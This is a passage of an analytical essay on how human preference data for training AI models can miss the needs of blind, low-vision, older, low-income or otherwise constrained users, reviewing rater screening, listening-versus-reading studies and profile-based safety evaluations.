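OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tests and a score of 6 on the writing test, then made the final choice subjectively. The company said it could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used the fourth criterion to try to widen the team's range. But that criterion concerned offensive speech, and someone who is good at spotting slurs may not know whether an instruction works with a screen reader.

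The ranking test matters most for this subject. Suppose it had included the earlier bank statement question, and OpenAI's researchers had preferred the answer that referred to the green button. A blind candidate who chose the answer that gave the button's name would have lost a mark for correctly judging what they needed.

How much this matters depends on how many test questions involve such a constraint. Imagine a blind candidate who agrees with the researchers on 80% of ordinary pairs, but on only 20% of pairs where screen reader access decides which answer is better. If q is the share of pairs in which access decides, the candidate's expected agreement is:

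0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 0.8 − 0.6q

This falls to 75% when q is one in twelve. If the test has no such pairs, the candidate scores 80% and gets the job.

A careless sighted candidate might also agree with the researchers 80% of the time when paying attention, but guess on some pairs and so agree on only half of those. If this candidate guesses on a share c of the pairs, their expected agreement is 0.8 − 0.3c, which is 75% when c is one in six. They would then have the same score as the first candidate, who lost points by knowing something the researchers had missed.

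The pressure to agree can continue after hiring. One data worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer scored workers weekly on quality-control tasks. In the same survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A worker who doesn't know what counts as a mistake has good reason to choose whatever most people would choose.

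Two of Rechkemmer and Yin's respondents described this worry in general crowdwork. One, who had depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and anxiety, believed some people had rejected answers because they "were not mainstream". Another, who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and complex post-traumatic stress disorder, avoided some tasks because unusual opinions left "a lot of room for 'error'". They could not know for certain why anyone rejected their work, but fear of rejection alone could change what a person submits.

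A blind rater in this position might choose the green-button answer because they expect the quality check to favour it. A demographic survey would count them as a blind rater, but the preference data would contain the choice a sighted person would make. This mismatch can arise without anyone intending it, and neither the survey nor the data would reveal it.

Employers may value disabled workers for how consistently they judge. In China, government agencies and technology companies have set up programmes that hire disabled people to annotate data, partly to meet employment quotas, according to Semafor's *The hidden army of workers in China influencing how AI is built*. *Good for tech* describes a skilled team of disabled annotators working on smart-home systems, which is different data work from RLHF. The job needed people who would interpret ambiguous data and shifting rules in the same way,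 and this stable, committed team did it well. Their expertise was in reaching a shared interpretation, so a developer hoping to learn how disabled users differ would need to ask them for something else.

Still, there is good reason to screen raters, because some click at random or rush through for the money. Rechkemmer and Yin discarded 103 of the 1,200 responses to their first survey as potentially unreliable, and three of the 34 responses to their second looked like spam. Random choices especially harm rare viewpoints. If one rater in a pool uses a screen reader and five others guess, the guesses can easily outweigh that rater's objections.

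OpenAI's results make it harder to say how much its screening test achieved. Its second group of raters, who did not take the test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. This suggests that screening was not the only thing keeping the work consistent, and that it did not make the chosen raters unusually alike. The evidence is not conclusive, because the suppliers may have vetted the second group themselves.

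Developers could check that candidates are careful without requiring them to share the researchers' views on matters of taste or need. Rechkemmer and Yin removed people who answered more than once or finished in under a minute, and neither rule excluded anyone for an unusual opinion. A rating test could include pairs in which one answer is useless to everyone, such as a reply about the wrong bank, and repeat a few pairs to see whether a candidate chooses the same way twice, with some allowance for fatigue. The test could also ask candidates who disagree with the researchers for a one-sentence reason, such as "my screen reader doesn't tell me which button is green," which someone who was guessing would struggle to write.

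## Do people with different abilities or devices prefer different answers?

Leaving a group out of the rater pool changes the preference data only if its members would have chosen differently. The most controlled test of this is *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which compared reading with listening. One group read 100 pairs of AI answers, and another heard a computer voice speak the same pairs. The groups favoured the same answer in only 53 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

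That result alone exaggerates the difference, because two groups of readers would also have disagreed about many of these pairs. Other results from the experiment are better evidence that listening changes what people prefer.

### One set of answers, read and heard

The 100 pairs came from conversations in the PRISM dataset, including 25 from the tenth of conversations in which the two answers differed most in length. Broukhim and colleagues recruited 106 people in the US through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and randomly assigned each person to read or listen. Twelve failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners.

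Each person judged 20 pairs of answers. They saw the earlier conversation as text, then read or heard the two answers one after the other, scored each on a slider from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect), and chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once before they could replay it. They spent an average of 136 seconds on each pair, compared with 79 seconds for readers.

Because the listeners were chosen at random, the two groups should have had similar tastes, so a consistent difference between them probably comes from the listening itself. But the experiment does not show what blind people prefer. Broukhim and colleagues did not recruit people who use screen readers, and their listeners could not skip ahead on first hearing, while a screen reader user can jump between headings or list items. The listeners also heard text that AI models had written for people to read.

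Individual scores were noisy in both groups. Broukhim and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves rather than from the people scoring them or from chance. For a single rater, it was 0.31 among listeners and 0.24 among readers. Averaging over more people helps. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of nine raters' average is:

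9r / (1 + 8r)

This gives about 0.80 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, close to the published figures of 0.81 and 0.74 for groups of about nine. The difference between listeners and readers could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that listening made people less consistent. The single-rater figures matter for training data because OpenAI collected only one label for most of its InstructGPT comparisons.

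### Why 53 matches out of 100 is weak evidence

A reliability of 0.8 describes how well the average scores separate good answers from bad ones across the whole set. But picking the better of two answers to the same prompt depends on the gap between their averages, which may be tiny. If the averages are 74 and 72, swapping a few raters could reverse the order.

Broukhim and colleagues therefore checked how consistent each group's preferences were. For 30 of the prompts, they repeatedly split each group in half at random and compared the halves' winners. The winners matched only about 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners.

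Half a group gives noisier averages than a whole one, so these percentages are not directly comparable with 53%. A rough correction is possible. If the gaps that two groups leave between answers have a correlation of ρ, and the gaps follow a bell curve, the groups pick the same winner with probability:

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A 55% match implies that ρ is about 0.16. Doubling the number of raters raises it to 2ρ/(1 + ρ), or about 0.27. Two full groups with identical tastes might therefore be expected to agree on around 59 pairs in 100, and they would agree on 53 or fewer about one time in eight.

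In a more convincing test from the same study, Broukhim and colleagues modelled the gap each person left between the two answers, allowing for differences between people and between prompts. Listening did not push preferences in one direction overall. But the model fitted the data much better when the effect of listening could vary from prompt to prompt, and chance alone would produce such an improvement less than once in a thousand tries. Across prompts, the effect had a standard deviation of about 13 points on the 100-point scale. Listening therefore seems to change which answers people prefer, in a direction that depends on the question.

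Both readers and listeners gave longer answers higher scores, but the same increase in length added about 4.9 points for readers and 3.5 for listeners, who can't skim a long answer as readers can. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), so the finding needs to be replicated.

The pairs of answers that most divided readers and listeners show how this can happen. When asked for an interesting fact about fish, one model gave three and another gave one. Readers preferred the answer with three facts (82 points to 48), while listeners preferred the one with a single fact (91 to 58). In another pair, one answer recommended something to watch and then continued into an invented conversation. Readers scored it about the same as the other answer (68 to 66), though some called the extra text junk or oddly formatted. Listeners, who could not skip the extra text, gave that answer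 34 points and the other 75.

These are the most extreme cases out of 100, and each average comes from about nine people, so the gaps would probably shrink if the comparison were repeated. Still, they suggest why a flaw that readers barely notice can ruin an answer for someone who has to hear every word.

Listeners also picked winners by smaller margins, scoring the two answers about 28 points apart on average, compared with about 42 for readers. A developer that discards weak preferences, as Anthropic did for its early assistant, could therefore lose more of the listeners' choices if it sets the cutoff using readers' scores. The voice may explain part of this, since the difference between listeners and readers shrank by about 61% in a follow-up with a more expressive voice.

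### Length and layout

All of these differences concern an answer's form (its length, order and layout). An answer can also fail because of its content (the information it gives and the steps it asks the user to take). One test is whether trimming or rearranging the same information would solve the problem. That would work for the three fish facts, but "click the green button" would still be missing the button's name.

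Broukhim and colleagues were very unlikely to detect this kind of content problem, because most of their prompts asked for facts, opinions, advice or recommendations, and nobody had to follow the instructions in an answer.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024), shows which parts of a judgement depend on whether people read or hear an answer. GPT-4 answered 80 questions of the sort people ask voice assistants. Some raters read the answers and others heard them, and three people scored each spoken answer from 0 to 2 on six criteria.

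| Criterion | Average when read | Average when heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. When raters marked an answer down for its length or amount of information, they usually complained that it was too long or gave too much information.

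The helpfulness scores were the same in both formats. Perhaps people who hear an overlong answer still consider it helpful, or the scores were too close to the maximum to show a difference. Either way, a developer that asked only about helpfulness would have concluded that these answers worked equally well in both.

Cho and colleagues then collected 20,000 comparisons from people who could only listen to the answers, and used them to train two small models. When the trained models were also given written instructions on how to speak clearly, listeners preferred their answers to the original models' answers, or rated the two about equal, in roughly three-quarters of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it is higher than the win rate alone, but the study shows that developers can collect and use listeners' preferences.

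Listening to a voice assistant differs from using a screen reader, though. Cho and colleagues instructed their models not to use numbered or bulleted lists, because a voice can't convey the layout. Blind people in a later interview study wanted lists, because screen readers have shortcuts for jumping between items. A developer who treated everyone who hears answers as one group could remove the layout that screen reader users rely on.

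Programmers who use screen readers have mixed experiences with simpler layouts. Many participants in *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) liked a plain-text view in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot because they could read everything with the arrow keys. One of them found that the view showed the changed code but left out the file names, which they needed.

Blind people, too, prefer longer answers to some questions. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. In a small preliminary survey, eight blind or low-vision people preferred the longer answers significantly more often, but the short answers in that dataset averaged about two words and the long ones about 41. Participants ranked the shorter answer higher when the question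 was about a single detail, such as the colour of a T-shirt.

Someone who prefers a 41-word answer to a two-word one could still dislike an answer several paragraphs long. They might also want different lengths for different tasks, so a setting that makes every answer brief would be a crude solution.

People with the same disability also disagree. For *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), six blind or low-vision people rated AI descriptions of street scenes. They strongly preferred a brief overview followed by specifics, and wanted directions and distances in metres or steps instead of generic warnings to watch out for cars. But they disagreed about how much detail to include, and still disagreed in a second round of testing.

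The preferred order affects a warning's form, but the distances add content that a generic warning lacks. A pedestrian who can't see the car needs to know how far away it is, though one who can see it may not notice the absence of that information.

### Instructions that assume sight

The best evidence on content comes from people trying to complete practical tasks. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people aged 33 to 73 about getting help with computer problems from online forums and AI tools, mainly ChatGPT. All used screen readers, and all used AI every day.

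In this study, a user told ChatGPT that they were blind and asked for screen-reader-friendly instructions for sharing an Excel document. ChatGPT told them to click the green button. Participants described other answers that referred them to the top right of the screen or to a screenshot, and some that said only "do this" or "navigate there". Participants needed the exact name of a control or the keys to press.

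A correct instruction can be useless if it is for the wrong setup. Eight participants wanted answers that matched their screen reader and browser, and seven were tired of describing that setup again in each new conversation. One said that if she forgot to mention Windows, she got instructions for a Mac.

Ten of the 14 preferred structured, step-by-step answers. One said he lost track when an answer put five actions in one sentence. Another wanted each step to include a check, such as "If it worked, you should hear this." Kodandaram and colleagues describe the preferred answer as concise, written for keyboard-only use, and specific about software versions.

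That kind of answer combines both types of change. Numbering the steps changes the form, while replacing a mouse click with a keyboard shortcut requires correct information about the software. Several participants had received shortcuts or menu items that did not exist. If a developer trained a model to give keyboard steps without checking them, its answers could look more accessible but still waste users' time.

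Mistakes also take blind users more effort to detect. A sighted person can often see at a glance that a button is missing, but a blind person may have to go through the whole window with a screen reader to be sure. Accuracy could therefore matter more to them than a friendly tone or extra background, although the interviewers did not ask them to choose between these.

ChatGPT's live video feature, which lets a user point a phone camera at something and talk about it, had a similar problem. Participants in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) found that it often responded as if they could see. Several found ways to coach it, such as telling it about their disability. Stating a need can help, but it doesn't always work, as the Excel example shows.

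In *LLM impact on BLV programming*, Chandrasekar, Couvillion and colleagues (2025) watched five blind or low-vision programmers try to understand and fix two short programs, rather than relying on the programmers' memories of their work. The programmers could use ChatGPT. In one program, ChatGPT and the computer's own error message both located a mistake in a function call on line 19, but that line contained two calls to the same function.

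Two participants heard the first call and were confused because it did not match the error described. One eventually found the second call. The other, who rarely listened to line numbers, searched for the function's name, changed a call elsewhere in the program and never recovered from the mistake. Saying "the second call on line 19" would have added only a few words.

ChatGPT also tended to explain an error and fix it in the same answer when participants had not said which they wanted. Chandrasekar and colleagues argue that this assumes the user can skim to the relevant part. They had also given the same prompts to five AI coding tools and found that the layout of the answers varied between tools, so users could not learn to look for the relevant part in one place.

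They believe sighted programmers would have spotted the two calls immediately. That seems likely, but they did not test any sighted programmers on the same task.

### What interviews can and cannot show

One blind user who cannot find "the green button" is enough to show that the instruction fails for somebody. Interviews are also good for learning why it fails and what would work instead, but they are much worse for measuring how common a need is.

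Ten of the 14 participants wanted structured steps. Even if Kodandaram and colleagues had picked these 14 at random from all blind people who use AI, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. But they recruited from a list of people who had joined earlier studies, and asked those people to tell others. They also required experience with AI tools, so these participants may be more skilled and more patient with technology than most blind people.

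A low count can also understate how common a problem is. Only four of the 14 people complained about overlong answers, but the conversations followed each person's own experiences, so others may have had the problem without mentioning it.

The study also included no sighted people for comparison. Sighted users want clear steps and dislike invented menu items too, so the interviews can't show which preferences are specific to blind people and which are widespread but more urgent for them.

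Huh and colleagues directly compared the preferences of 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people. Participants ranked answers that human experts, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini gave to questions about photos. Both groups ranked the experts and GPT-4V above Gemini, often because those answers contained more information. A dataset that recorded only overall preferences would have shown much the same order for both groups.

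Their ratings on separate criteria were less alike. Blind and low-vision participants found Gemini's shorter answers more relevant, because GPT-4V often added details they had not asked for, such as a shirt's surroundings when they asked about its colour. They also found GPT-4V's frequent comments on blurry photos repetitive, unless a comment explained why the model could not answer. They still ranked GPT-4V above Gemini overall, but might have liked it more without the extra material.

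This result qualifies the interview findings, because people with different abilities do not always prefer different answers, particularly when one answer is plainly richer than another. Their preferences may differ only when they rate each quality separately, or when one of the candidate answers fits the user's needs.

Sighted participants in the study who could see the photos gave Gemini lower ratings for its errors. Blind and low-vision participants, who could not check the answers against the photos, found those from all three sources plausible. Their preferences are good evidence about which details are useful or tiresome, but weaker evidence about whether an answer is true.

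### Age

Much larger samples exist for age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk with two unnamed models at once and choose between them. The study covered 28 models and grouped people by age, ethnicity and politics.

Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared slightly more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

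These results are good evidence that younger and older rater pools can favour different models, but they do not show why. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have preferred different models partly because they asked about different things. Eyesight, hearing, memory and familiarity with AI could also play a part, but the published rankings do not separate their effects.

The oldest group also combines 56-year-old office workers with any participants in their eighties. All its members were willing to do online studies, so it probably includes few of the older people who struggle most with technology. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

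Age may matter less in other kinds of work. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, ratings were broadly consistent among people aged 25 to 64. People aged 65 to 74 gave only 97 evaluations, too few to tell whether their ratings differed. One possible reason the two studies disagree is that specialists judging work in their own field may have more in common than members of the public discussing whatever they like.

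### Reading level, memory, phones and data costs

None of these experiments compared raters by reading level, cognitive disability, screen size or the price of mobile data. They give reasons to expect that people with these constraints have different preferences, but they didn't measure this directly.

Research on AI and accessible websites has a similar imbalance. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviews 33 studies published up to November 2025. Missing or vague image descriptions came up in 21 of them, poor colour contrast in 16, and reading level in one. Nine studies list blind or low-vision participants, and one of those also included three deaf or hard-of-hearing people. None lists participants recruited because of a cognitive disability. The review covers websites rather than chatbot answers, so it can't show what other research exists on chatbots.

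A shortage of raters doesn't seem to be the reason. In the 2020 survey of Mechanical Turk workers, about twice as many people reported learning difficulties as difficulty seeing.

Some findings about blind users may also apply to people with memory impairments. If a person with good recall loses track of five actions in one sentence, someone with a memory impairment will probably find it at least as hard, and numbered steps could help both. But the keyboard shortcuts that suit an experienced screen reader user could make things worse for someone with a memory impairment by adding more to remember.

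Speech keeps the fluent readers in most of these studies from skimming an answer, but it may make the answer usable for someone who reads slowly or not at all. Simple words and short sentences might help in both speech and text. Cho and colleagues borrowed that advice from radio, where listeners cannot go back over a sentence. But the listeners' scores do not show what people with low literacy would choose, because the researchers did not set out to study raters who had difficulty reading.

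The effect of using a phone would be easier to test. Researchers could copy Broukhim and colleagues' design, randomly assigning people to judge the same pairs on a phone or a laptop. Long answers and wide tables would probably lose more often on the phone, but how much more often is unknown. Random assignment would also separate the effect of the screen from the effect of being someone who owns only a phone.

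Expensive data mainly affects what kind of content people prefer. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes, so the text itself costs almost nothing to receive, while a short video can use thousands of times as much data. Someone who pays by the megabyte therefore has little reason to mind a long written answer, but good reason to prefer written steps to a link to a video tutorial. A rater with unlimited broadband might choose the link.

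## Can raters judge an answer for someone whose life differs from theirs?

No developer can hire a rater for every disability, device and pay pattern, so most ratings come from people judging on someone else's behalf. A rater may judge an answer badly because nobody has described the user's circumstances. A description might fix that, but the rater could still misjudge what those circumstances are like to live with.

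### A budget that suits the rater

Suppose a user asks how to save money each month, and the assistant gives three tips: set up an automatic transfer to savings on the first of the month, do one big shop at a discount supermarket outside town, and cook the week's meals on Sunday. A rater with a salary, a car and free Sundays would probably approve of all three.

Suppose the user is a courier with irregular pay. She and the rater both take home an average of $1,500 a month, pay $1,300 in bills and transfer $100 to savings. The rater has $100 left every month. The courier earns $1,100 one month and $1,900 the next, so she is $300 short in the first month and has $500 left in the second. Over the two months, both save $200 and have another $200 to spend, but the courier had to cover the $300 shortfall, perhaps by paying her rent late or using a credit card.

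She would have been $200 short even without the transfer, so the tip caused only part of the problem. She needed different advice, such as keeping money from good months in her current account until she had enough to cover a bad one. If she has no car, bus fares or delivery charges could cancel out what she saves by shopping at the supermarket. If she has chronic fatigue, she might need days to recover from the Sunday cooking.

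The rater can't learn any of this from the question. A thoughtful rater might wonder about irregular pay, but has no more reason to think of that than of diabetes or a shared kitchen.

### Scoring advice with and without a profile

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the judgment of an answer depends on the user's circumstances. They started with Reddit posts asking for advice on health or money. An AI model turned these into general questions without personal details, and two researchers chose 48 of them.

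People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including income, debt, health, family and technical literacy. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once. The researchers kept 72 profiles.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without access to the profiles. OpenAI's o3 model scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular clients. The scores reflected how likely the advice was to cause harm, how serious the harm could be, and whether the answer gave adequate warnings.

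| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Money, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Money, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

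The score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, but usually rose a little for clients with money and support.

All these scores came from an AI judge. Kempermann and colleagues refined its instructions on trial examples but did not validate it at scale against human experts. The results therefore show that a profile changes this judge's scores, but they don't show that human raters would miss the same risks without one.

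The judge's instructions also made this result more likely, because they allowed it to take off one point for a highly vulnerable client and add one for a client with strong resources. But scores for highly vulnerable clients fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points, so a drop of at least 0.8 points would remain even if the judge had applied this rule every time. The rule did not cover medium-vulnerability clients, whose scores on health questions still fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

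One highly vulnerable client, James, closely resembles the courier. He is a single father who earns about $18,000 a year from delivery driving and odd jobs, and has $3,500 of credit card debt and no savings. The question was whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The answer recommended putting the full amount in a savings account while deciding, then covering emergencies and paying off expensive debt before considering investments such as "CD ladders".

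Kempermann and colleagues point out that James's card probably charges over 20% interest, while savings earn about 4%. On $3,500, that difference costs him about $47 a month. The loss is modest if he reads on, because the next step tells him to pay off the card. The jargon may matter more, since James avoids complicated financial platforms. The judge scored such cases 2 or 3, but a human adviser might reasonably have been more lenient, so the lack of validation matters.

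The danger is clearer for another client, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. The answer to a general question about losing weight recommended eating less and weighing oneself once or twice a week, and mentioned a history of disordered eating only at the end.

### What users would disclose

Users could supply the missing information themselves. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues recruited 100 regular users of AI models and ten professionals for each topic. The users ranked the 14 facts by how likely they were to mention them, and the professionals ranked the same facts by their relevance to safe advice. The researchers then added the top one, three or five facts to each question and collected new answers.

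Even with five facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose only from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the scores the judge gave without the full profile. Using the professionals' ranking instead of the users' made no significant difference, because the two groups mostly chose the same facts.

Kempermann and colleagues call the effect minimal, but it seems larger in their figures. When the question included the professionals' top five facts, the gap for highly vulnerable clients shrank by about half or more on money questions. On health questions, it shrank by more than a third for Claude and Gemini. Some of the reduction may have come from the judge, which could now read those facts in the question even without the profile.

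The rankings also suggest what users would leave out. Users did not put health or disability in their top five for any money topic, and professionals included it only for debt. A courier with chronic fatigue would probably mention her income when asking about a budget, but might not mention the fatigue that makes Sunday cooking unrealistic. Neither group put technical literacy in its top five for any topic, and transport was not among the 14 facts.

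These rankings show what people say they would disclose, which may differ from what they type. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee a suitable answer, as the blind user found when ChatGPT recommended clicking a green button.

### Evidence from real conversations

People reveal a lot about themselves over time. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used an AI model to build health profiles from earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored answers in later health conversations with and without these profiles, using a slightly modified version of Kempermann and colleagues' rubric.

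The judge rated 29.3% of 5,657 conversations high-risk without the profile and 44.9% with it. About one in four conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Ratings of fitness advice worsened most. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises to someone who had had surgery on the small intestine, and the judge warned of a severe hernia when given that history.

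Under one rule, this judge could also take off a point for vulnerable users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore looked at its separate scores for likelihood, severity and safeguards, which the rule did not affect. All three moved towards greater risk, so the rule alone probably does not explain the change.

That still doesn't show that the judge was right. It had to look for vulnerabilities in the profile before scoring, which could have made any answer seem riskier. Researchers could check this by giving it an unrelated person's profile and seeing whether the scores fell just as far. One of the researchers found a specific problem in each of 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk, but the judge had made those ratings without profiles.

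Other benchmarks also include questions whose right answer depends on the user. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models requests that would be harmless from most people but risky from someone with a particular medical condition or criminal record. On average, the models refused only 18.6% of the risky requests. Those models are now old, and refusal is rarely the right response to a user constraint, since someone without a car, for example, just needs different shopping advice.

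Some newer benchmarks cover more of daily life. *PSG-Agent* (2025) includes money, work and education, while *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) uses profiles that include disability and emotional state to test models that interpret images. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark about students, uses AI-written questions that hint at a student's situation without stating it, which may be closer to how people ask for help. All three focus on safety, so a model could do well on them and still give harmless advice that the user can't follow.

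### Predicting other people's reactions

A profile helps only if the person reading it can work out what it means for the user. There is little direct evidence on how well human raters do this for AI advice, but researchers have studied similar judgements.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people in the US submitted their own social media posts and marked the emotions they had expressed. Strangers then tried to identify those emotions. Each post went to three people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these.

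The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the author's emotions people identified with how many of their guesses were right. Strangers with backgrounds similar to the author's scored 0.32, only slightly higher than the 0.28 scored by strangers with dissimilar backgrounds. AI models scored 0.40.

Many judgements about advice are easier than picking from 27 emotions. A rater doesn't need much empathy to know that someone without a car can't drive to the supermarket. These results are more relevant to reactions that may not be in a profile, such as how discouraging a long answer feels to someone who is already exhausted.

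Agreement between raters can also be misleading. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) examined how well people predict what members of another political group will find offensive, a task also used in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023). Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting Democrats' reactions than when giving their own, but Independents predicted Democrats' reactions more accurately than Republicans did. Raters may agree because they share a stereotype of the other group, so a developer shouldn't treat agreement as proof of good judgment.

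People can also have objections that neither their profile nor a standard test would reveal. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research tool that uses papers people choose to tailor reports to their interests. The tool did well in tests with simulated users and AI judges. When 21 computer science researchers tried it, they were satisfied with 73% of what they rated, but they also revealed nine common problems that the earlier tests had missed, such as suggestions that would have narrowed a report too much.

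The team then had four AI judges predict which results users had liked. The judges had the same material as the users, plus six examples. None did significantly better than guessing "liked" every time, which would have been right about two-thirds of the time. A human colleague might have done better, though, and a constraint such as having no car is probably easier to predict than a researcher's taste.

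### Giving human raters a description

Human raters seem able to use written context. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) added invented details, such as whether the user had high blood pressure, to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Raters checked how well two answers fitted these details before choosing between them.

Raters who saw a description of the user with the question agreed with one another about 3 to 9 percentage points more often than raters who saw only the question, but the increase was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of models. They also cited style less and content more when explaining their choices. Because the users were imaginary, the study could not test whether the people described would agree with the raters.

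Describing the user to raters may not be enough. When only the raters saw the details, the three match-ups had the same winners as before. When the models saw the details too, the winner changed in two of the three. One possible reason is that two generic answers often miss the same need, so even a well-informed rater has no better answer to choose. A developer who gives raters a profile should therefore include some answers written for that profile.

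Income may be particularly hard to judge. Malaviya and colleagues had people and an AI judge rate how relevant generic answers were to different users. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 for users of different ages but only 0.28 for users in different economic circumstances. Each figure is based on only 25 questions, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about AI scores on money advice.

### Asking the user

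A model could also ask about the user's circumstances instead of guessing. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14,000 scenarios from Reddit posts and synthetic examples. Giving the models background on the user raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. The researchers then built a system that chooses which facts to ask for, using 2.7 questions on average. It improved safety scores by up to 31.6%, which suggests that a few well-chosen questions can provide much of the benefit of a full profile.

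Real users may have less patience for follow-up questions. People surveyed by Balepur and colleagues disliked these questions because they had to explain their needs again for every request. One participant wanted the tool to "know about me once then act accordingly". Blind users similarly complained about having to describe their screen reader and browser in each new conversation.

A saved profile would avoid the repetition, but the company might then hold more sensitive information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest keeping profiles on the user's device, letting them expire, or giving the user control over them.

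Developers also have to decide when a clarifying question is worth interrupting the user. *HelpBench* (2026), which tested advice on privacy, safety and security, found potentially problematic or harmful advice in one in ten answers, often because the model had not accounted for the user's context. It did not settle when a model should answer fully at once and when it should first ask for more information.

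The inheritance answer ended by offering more tailored advice if the user shared details such as emergency savings and expensive debts. Those were good details to ask for, but the offer came after a long plan that James might have found confusing or given up on. Asking about debt first could have led to a much shorter answer telling him to pay off the credit card. But a rater who didn't know about the debt might well have preferred the full plan to a single question.

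## How does a missing constraint become a norm of helpfulness?

Raters tend to favour advice over questions. Movva, Milli and colleagues found in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026) that, in the comparisons Anthropic collected for its early assistant, answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question were about 7 percentage points more likely to win. They trained a small network to find the main ways paired answers differ, had an AI model describe each difference in words, and measured how each one correlated with raters' choices, controlling for length. Because the results are correlations, raters may favour answers with a particular feature because of something else that comes with it.

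Movva and colleagues split how preference data is made into three steps: someone writes a prompt, one or more models produce candidate answers, and a rater picks one. Training then fits a single score to all the raters' choices. A user's constraint can drop out at any of the three steps or in training, and a developer who preserves it at one stage may still lose it at the next.

### Losses before training starts

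The most obvious loss happens when the people affected are not among the raters. If every rater can see the green button, they keep voting for the green-button answer in the bank statement comparison, and the record looks like agreement.

Different pools of raters express different preferences. Reddit users and visitors to the public site LMArena favor answers with flippant jokes, while Anthropic's paid raters disfavor them. The prompts and candidate answers also differed between these datasets, so differences between the raters may explain only part of the contrast.

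Adding a blind rater does little if no prompt involves anything that depends on sight. That rater might choose between two poems about autumn exactly as a sighted person would. The useful disagreements come from prompts about finding a menu, reading a chart or filling in a form, so a developer has to collect such prompts too.

Preferences collected on narrow prompts can also be misleading elsewhere. In Community Alignment, a dataset with candidate answers written to reflect different values, an emphasis on environmental sustainability cut an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The topic was irrelevant to those prompts. Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters disliked the cause, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still carry the penalty over to questions where sustainability matters.

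The same could happen to keyboard instructions. If nearly all prompts come from people using a mouse, raters may treat a line of keyboard shortcuts as clutter, and the reward model may learn to give lower scores to responses that include one. Because the reward model takes the prompt as input, it could learn an exception for users who mention a screen reader, but only if its training data includes prompts that mention one.

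The constraint can also be lost because no candidate answer accommodates it, as when neither answer mentions that a bank branch can print the statement. Raters can express a preference only about features that vary between the paired answers, which Movva and colleagues call "measurable preferences".

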